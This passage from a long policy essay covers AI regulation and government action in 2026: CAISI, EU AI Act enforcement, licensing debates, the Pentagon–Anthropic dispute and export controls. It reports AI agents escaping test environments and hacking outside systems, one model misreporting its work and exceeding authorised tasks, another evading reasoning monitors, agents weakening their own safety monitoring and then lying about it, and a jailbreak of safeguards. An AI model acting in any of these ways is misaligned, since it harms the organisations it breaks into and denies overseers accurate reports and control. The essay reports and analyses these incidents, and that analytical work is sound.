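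The same month, the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the reports with two White House officials on 26 June. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

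Some observers told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Others feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The second fear is hard to dismiss now that CAISI's findings are no longer published. The White House could ignore a serious danger that CAISI found, and Congress wouldn't know to object.

Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a legal mandate, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to follow CAISI's advice. As Hatheway argues, a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, even if the reviewers are very good.

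### What the European Union can compel

The EU has more legal power than either of the other two. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control.

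*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office can escalate a case. It can demand documents and other information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

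The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. A fine on worldwide turnover gives the EU some influence over companies elsewhere, which it needs because it has no frontier developer of its own. But the EU can't halt a training run in California, and a company that found the rules too burdensome could keep its best models out of Europe.

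The AI Office moved quickly once it had these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A small agency can easily spot a missing document, but it will find it much harder to judge whether a 200-page risk assessment is right.

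The EU AI Office needs more staff to regulate frontier AI. Its two units that handle compliance and advanced-model risks employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. In 2026 it filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which had been vacant when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

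The EU's earlier law on large online platforms suggests how enforcement of AI rules might go. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings alone made platforms take the law more seriously. This pace may be fast enough for social media, but AI companies can release several generations of models in the time such a case takes.

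### Whether the AI Act covers a company's own tests

The first serious dispute is about models that companies were still testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews).

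The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026, though it could delay them until January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the answers.

Some lawyers think the EU AI Act doesn't apply to internal deployment, in which a company uses a model itself without releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question how far the Act covers such use, and analyses the two exemptions that matter most. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

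A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. The problem is that the law then takes effect only after containment has failed. The threat of a large fine might still make companies more careful, but it is a poor safeguard against an irreversible escape.

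Another reading avoids this problem because Article 55 requires makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) points out. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts agree, the Commission could ask about containment before anything escapes.

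OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and companies now use unreleased models to help build their successors. A law that applies only once a model is sold doesn't cover this period of internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so the EU AI Act's ambiguity about it seems to come from how legislators wrote the Act rather than from an inherent limit of regulation.

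### Disclosure, audits and approval

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha and colleagues, 2024) examines the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. These tools require very different capacities from a government. Registration mostly requires a list of developers and a penalty for failing to register. Disclosure requires staff who can recognise when a report leaves something out. Auditing lets the government use outside firms' expertise, but it then has to check the auditors. Licensing is the most demanding, because an official must decide whether a model or a company is safe enough without a reliable test.

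*An FDA for AI*, by Carpenter and Ezell, discusses approval regulation, a strict form of licensing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker produces satisfactory evidence from clinical trials. Applying this approach to AI would ease the government's shortage of information, because a company that kept its test results secret would not get permission to sell. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider such a regime for frontier AI, but should do a good deal of groundwork before applying it.

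Dean Ball would rather have governments supervise AI companies as they do banks than approve each AI product. He told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that AI products change too often for individual approval. A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it, whereas an AI company may update its model every few weeks. Bank supervisors examine how the whole business manages risk and tell it what needs attention. Ball would choose which AI companies to supervise by their research and development spending, which they already track carefully for tax purposes. He expects any threshold based on computing power to become outdated.

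His model is better suited to loss of control than the FDA's, because a supervisor who oversees the company can examine models it never intends to sell. But it needs experienced examiners who visit repeatedly, and governments find these people hardest to hire. Ball proposes that private bodies do much of the work under government charter, which would move the hiring problem to organisations that can pay more.

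Critics usually object that requiring approval would cause delays. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called one proposal for testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, also quotes his prediction that China would win as a result.

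How long companies wait for a decision depends heavily on staffing. Suppose one team needs a month on average to review a model, so it can handle 12 a year. If companies submit models at random times and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to decision as 1/(12 − a) years, where a is the number of models submitted each year. The average is two months with six models, four months with nine, and a full year with eleven. Adding a second, equally fast team would cut the year-long average to less than six weeks.

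If a new model earns good money for only a few months, as Ball believes, a year's delay would ruin the product. So Sacks is right about an underfunded agency. But the second team would cost a few million dollars, far less than the companies would lose by waiting. People who oppose both approval rules and a bigger agency budget are partly responsible for the queue they complain about.

### How companies could capture the regulator

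Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Even without bribery, it can begin with the government's shortage of expertise, because lawmakers who can't write technical rules themselves tend to borrow a company's draft.

Anthropic has been lobbying for a draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. An independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report an impending disaster to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. No other department could order a halt.

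The draft would let a laboratory pay its evaluator as long as this didn't compromise the evaluator's independence. But only a handful of laboratories would need an evaluator, so each evaluator could depend on a few clients. An evaluator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, so it might hesitate to give a client bad news. The Commerce Department might also hesitate, since its main mission is to promote economic growth.

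Regulation can also keep rivals out. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.6% of one company's $3.3 billion development budget, but 10% of a rival's $200 million budget. The larger company could benefit from the rules even if they did nothing for safety.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The leaked bill lends some support to this accusation, particularly its high threshold and its limit on which agencies can act. Anthropic's public position became tougher a few weeks later, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a five-part plan for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the plan. Companies would assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and submit to outside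 tests. Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Safeguards would have to keep pace with capabilities.

| | Bill leaked in October 2026 | Amodei's plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Registered evaluators, whom the laboratory may pay | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
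| What the government could block | A model's release | Training or deployment |
| When it could act | After convincing a judge of a risk above the harm threshold | When capabilities pass set limits and safeguards haven't kept up |
| Other authorities | No other federal body could order a halt | States could pass stricter rules |

Anthropic already does part of what the plan would require. It has begun assessing the risks of internal use and has outside evaluators working inside the company. Some details count against the suspicion that Amodei wants to impose Anthropic's existing costs on its competitors. Anthropic is planning to try a waiting period of only 14 days, so a legal minimum of 60 would slow it down too. InfoCom also reports that companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules, whereas a company looking for easy protection would normally ask for immunity.

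Amodei's motives matter less than how the rules would work. Congress could take a good idea from a self-interested company and remove the parts that serve only the company. The FRONTIER Act partly attempts this. Its spending and revenue thresholds exempt small companies from review by the licensed evaluators, and federal auditors would check every year whether there were enough evaluators and whether they were independent. But the thresholds leave a safety gap, because a small company that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities could be dangerous and still fall below them.

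Ball worries more about capture by other groups. He expects therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions to use a central AI regulator to protect jobs, and points to existing laws that block AI mental health services. Such a regulator could regulate AI very strictly and still do little about catastrophic risk.

Companies can also influence government decisions when there is no regulator. According to Transformer, business leaders helped decide what happened to Mythos and Fable, without published criteria or a public record. A formal agency would at least have some rules that outsiders could hold it to.

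### Regulating early or waiting

Ball argues more broadly that regulation creates path dependency, meaning that early choices become hard to reverse. Nobody knows whether AI will become a cheap commodity or make a few companies enormously powerful. Rules written for the wrong future could do harm. If they made open-weight models too risky to publish, for example, they might remove one of the main checks on those companies. He would wait to regulate until it is clearer how the technology will develop.

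The AI Act offers some evidence for his view. Legislators wrote its exemptions for research and testing before AI agents had started breaking out of tests, and the Commission now has to argue that the exemptions don't cover such cases. But the EU has also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, before they applied. Legislatures can evidently soften early rules, at least when industry wants them to, but tightening them may be harder.

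Waiting makes strict rules harder to pass. Fifteen months after the interview, the companies are richer, more people depend on their products, and the armed forces have more contracts with them. AI also develops faster than legislation. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU took two of those years to go from passing the AI Act to enforcing it against the makers of these models. With the same delay, an American law passed in early 2027 would take effect in early 2029, and Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive before then.

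Ball's argument is therefore stronger the further away one expects AGI to be. If AGI is 15 years away, governments could watch for a few years and then write much better rules at little risk, but if it is two years away, they will have no later opportunity to use what everyone has learned.

Ball would wait on some regulation, but he favours mandatory transparency and whistleblower protection now because they would help in almost any future. He opposed California's first major AI safety bill in 2024 but supported Senate Bill 53 a year later, after seeing what newer models could do. The same reasoning supports funding CAISI. A government can hire trained testers and get access to models without committing to a particular theory of AI, and if the danger turns out to be small, it will have wasted perhaps $84 million a year.

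A legal power to stop a company is harder to fit into Ball's approach, since officials could misuse it and a bad standard might last for decades. But the government will probably act in an emergency whether or not Congress has prepared for one. It had no law designed for Mythos, so it used export controls. A narrow power to halt training or release, with published criteria, quick court review and an expiry date, would carry some of the risk Ball describes, but it would be easier to correct than whatever a frightened administration improvised.

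## How the US government used its powers over AI companies in 2026

Several times in 2026, the US government made, or tried to make, AI companies change their plans. It owned none of them, so it relied on procurement rules, export controls and private requests. These episodes show how one government behaves when it thinks a developer has defied it or endangered the country, but they are a small sample, all from one administration and mostly involving one company, Anthropic. Such emergency powers are worth having if officials use them quickly and on sound technical grounds, explain themselves, allow an appeal and leave people safer.

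### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Their contract terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms and allowed offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

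In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without human involvement. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the military had no interest in either and that such surveillance was illegal, DW reported. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later complained that officials would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. An elected government has a good argument that the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide what its army does.

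Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. He thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, but he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary.

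On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps suspect suppliers out of sensitive military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Hegseth chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act lets a president remove the safeguards from an AI model.

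At 3:47pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government's entire written rationale is a four-page memo that Michael dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

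The technical grounds were poor. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But a deployed Claude model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and relied instead on the government's lack of trust in Anthropic. Their one example of Claude refusing government work was from 2025, when it rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

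### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered, besides sabotage | Otherwise subverting a system | Otherwise manipulating a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
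| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC, 25 September |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The court majority in Washington found that the government had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and dropped the company as a supplier only because of a contract dispute. Those judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that motives were irrelevant under Section 4713.

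National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training a model to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation. Every leading developer trains its models this way, so the Pentagon could apply the designation to any of them. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

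The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin ruled against the much wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

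Anthropic got independent review only after the punishment had begun. In a preliminary order on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, Lin (2026) restored the situation that existed before them but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic could also appeal to the Pentagon itself, which reaffirmed its decision in early June.

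Nobody has shown that the designation made AI safer, but it did test the idea that private companies can act as a check on a government. Anthropic's refusal made the surveillance question public and put the government's reasons before judges, which employees of a state project could hardly have done. But the Pentagon still got AI, because OpenAI signed its own contract within hours.

### The executive order of 2 June

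Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company first shared with selected organisations in April, gave officials a reason to examine new models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have set up a review of up to 90 days, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Buntz reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had called Trump to argue that the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

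The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days for testing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had wanted 14, and that the only other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The government apparently lost two-thirds of its testing time after phone calls from three people, two of whom run companies that develop frontier models. It held no public consultation where anyone could have argued for keeping the longer period.

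Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a model qualifies for review only if it is good at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its overseers, wouldn't qualify on those grounds alone. The plan is sensible for the models it covers. The government sees a model before the developer's other partners do and helps choose which of them get it early, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can fix their systems before criminals attack them.

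A company can decline to take part. If it takes part and disputes how officials classify its model, the order gives it no right of appeal and expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The order is public, but its threshold is secret.

The order rules out compulsory licences only under its section on frontier models. Officials could still look for the authority to require one in another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

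### Why Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards pass questions about hacking or biology to a less capable model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic meant it for a limited group of organisations doing defensive security work.

Amazon and other companies warned the government that people could bypass these safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Amodei resisted.

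At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order took effect at once and applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

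Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public description of the bypass, though the company had an incentive to play the bypass down. A user asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model has to find a flaw to fix it, and someone who knows where a flaw is may be able to exploit it. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability.

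Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards only in particular circumstances. A universal jailbreak would unlock most of the model's hacking abilities. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding one. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch misuse quickly.

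Officials still had some reason to worry. Honest programmers ask AI to fix their code every day, so a company can't easily block that request without ruining the product. A narrow trick might also lead to a broader one. The government may have had classified evidence, but it published none, and by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had received only an oral account.

Even if the danger was serious, controlling access by nationality was a strange response. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and the order allowed every American to use Fable 5. In practice, it kept the model from American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The order also interrupted the defensive work that Mythos 5 was meant for. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to a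 Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

### A power designed for exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A Harvard Law Review essay raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives a reply. Experts told Reuters that the export rules don't control this kind of remote access.

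The Commerce Department can issue an "is informed" letter quickly because few people have to agree to it. Officials at the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but Under Secretary Kessler acknowledged, in remarks reported by S&P Global, that Commerce doesn't need their formal approval for these letters. This saved time on 12 June, but it also meant that no other department had to approve Lutnick's reasoning. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick with questions about this new use of his powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

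Anthropic negotiated with the government, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress" and allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. About 100 organisations regained access. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

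Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, according to the Financial Times report that Engadget cites. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had also added safeguards against the bypass that Amazon's researchers had identified, although some users then complained that Fable 5 worked less well. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test frontier models before release, assign research teams to government priorities, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

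These changes probably made Fable 5 somewhat safer. How much safer depends on how bad the bypass was, which outsiders still can't judge. The severity scale could also help other companies. The episode made the 2 June review process look less voluntary, because Anthropic promised pre-release testing while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its best products again.

### The request to pause cryptography research

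The government used a gentler method when AI began to threaten encryption. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Any further work would go through small teams coordinating closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

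In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government, consulted it about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

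The technical grounds were much stronger in this case than in February or June. Both companies had found weaknesses, and a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publicly called the discovery new and valid. The government also had a better reason to say little, since a full explanation could help attackers. Because the NSA made a request, not an order, the companies could refuse part of it without first going to court.

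It is harder to say whether a pause would make people safer. It would reduce the chance of a leak while everyone replaces the vulnerable systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward to the first half of 2027 for their own. But it would also delay the discovery of other weaknesses, which a hostile government might find first. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and an unrepaired weakness can be useful to it. Its public advice doesn't suggest that it wanted to keep these weaknesses for itself, since it has urged organisations to move quickly to newer encryption standards that don't share them. Still, if all such research went through the NSA, outsiders would have to trust it to tell them about weaknesses in their systems.

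### A fast state or an arbitrary one

Supporters of strong government control can take some encouragement from June. A model available to hundreds of millions of users was offline the same day officials heard that people might be able to misuse it. The government lifted its order eighteen days later, after the company had tightened its safeguards. By contrast, the European Commission, which has a law designed for AI, waited until late November for the companies' formal answers about agents that had escaped in the summer. Officials can't always tell how serious a warning is when they receive it, and if the bypass had been universal, a delay of months could have been disastrous.

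Critics see the same events as opaque and perhaps selective. In February the administration tried to drive Anthropic out of government business, and a judge later found that it did so in retaliation. In June the administration shut down Anthropic's models while GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, stayed on sale. Officials were also discussing whether the government should buy shares in AI companies, which gave them an obvious reason to avoid any appearance of favouritism.

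The evidence of selective treatment in June is weaker than it first looks. The administration gave Anthropic an order but only asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, which OpenAI did. However, GPT-5.6 wasn't yet on general release, and Anthropic had reportedly already turned down a request. Officials who wanted only to reduce the risk might therefore have treated the two companies differently too.

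The opacity is harder to defend. Officials may need to act before they can explain themselves fully, but writing the company an explanation need not have taken long. Secrecy wasn't an obvious obstacle, since the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful, but a judge would have had little time to examine it. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first court order against the Pentagon, and the export controls lasted only 18 days. A company in that position will usually make concessions before a court can rule.

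Much of the public record exists because the companies were separate from the government. Anthropic published its account of the June order on the day it received the order, and it saw the documents behind its supply-chain designation only after it sued. Officials running a state project could switch off a dangerous model just as quickly, but an engineer who thought the officials had acted for the wrong reasons would have no company to publish the objection or take it to court.

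## What voluntary self-restraint by AI companies has achieved

Federal officials made an AI company change its plans only a few times in 2026. Otherwise, American companies mostly decided for themselves what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The EU had only just begun enforcing its rules, and the United States had no binding federal rules specific to frontier AI. The year therefore offers fairly good evidence of what companies do when most restraint is voluntary and their leaders say the technology is dangerous.

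### How companies restrain themselves

Most leading developers publish a safety framework. It lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protection it will add if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as one reason to slow down.

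OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company releases a model in stages, first in sealed research environments, then to staff for practical work, and finally to the public. Each move requires a safety review. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. Outside pressure comes mostly from reputation, since a company that breaks its promises may lose customers or staff if people find out.

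In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether a company uses outside testers. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a criterion the framework didn't mention scored 0%, and exemplary protection scored 100%. Anthropic came first with 35 out of 100. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, also gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+ (Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue*, 2025).

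Companies can improve their SaferAI scores quickly. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it nine months later. However, SaferAI based its scores on published frameworks, so a high score is better evidence of a good plan than of good conduct. DeepMind objected that the report left out some of its safety work.

### When companies held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

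OpenAI's decision to give up a launch while competing fiercely with Anthropic is probably the best recent example of voluntary restraint. Many customers would have struggled to detect the faults that led to the decision. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Its agents' break-ins were already in the news, and another badly behaved model could have harmed the company more than a delay.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's own account of the tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.1 had failed at honest reporting,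 among other things. GPT-6.2 may well report more honestly than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI alone decided how much improvement was enough.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also briefly paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI now checks that the sealed environments still hold by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of them.

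Anthropic has also made decisions that put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei listed several in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, so that selected partners could fix security flaws first. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He also says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate biology that competitors advertise their looser filters.

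These sacrifices seem real, but a company can give up a lot for a safeguard and still run it badly. Anthropic later disclosed that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses, had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed at the time. It then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

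### Incidents that OpenAI missed or reported late

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one June case, an agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Information Age reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

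OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach was worse than the breach's direct effects. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the company learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. A few days later, it published new rules for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted this one.

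OpenAI also did not notice when its agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions. Another intrusion followed on 20 September, weeks after OpenAI had announced new safeguards. In October, according to ABC News, the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

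As Görgen notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If so, this was a clear case of racing, and OpenAI's internal process didn't stop it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing 19 embarrassing cases. That total doesn't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company that searches harder for incidents will find more. Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

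### Anthropic's weaker promise

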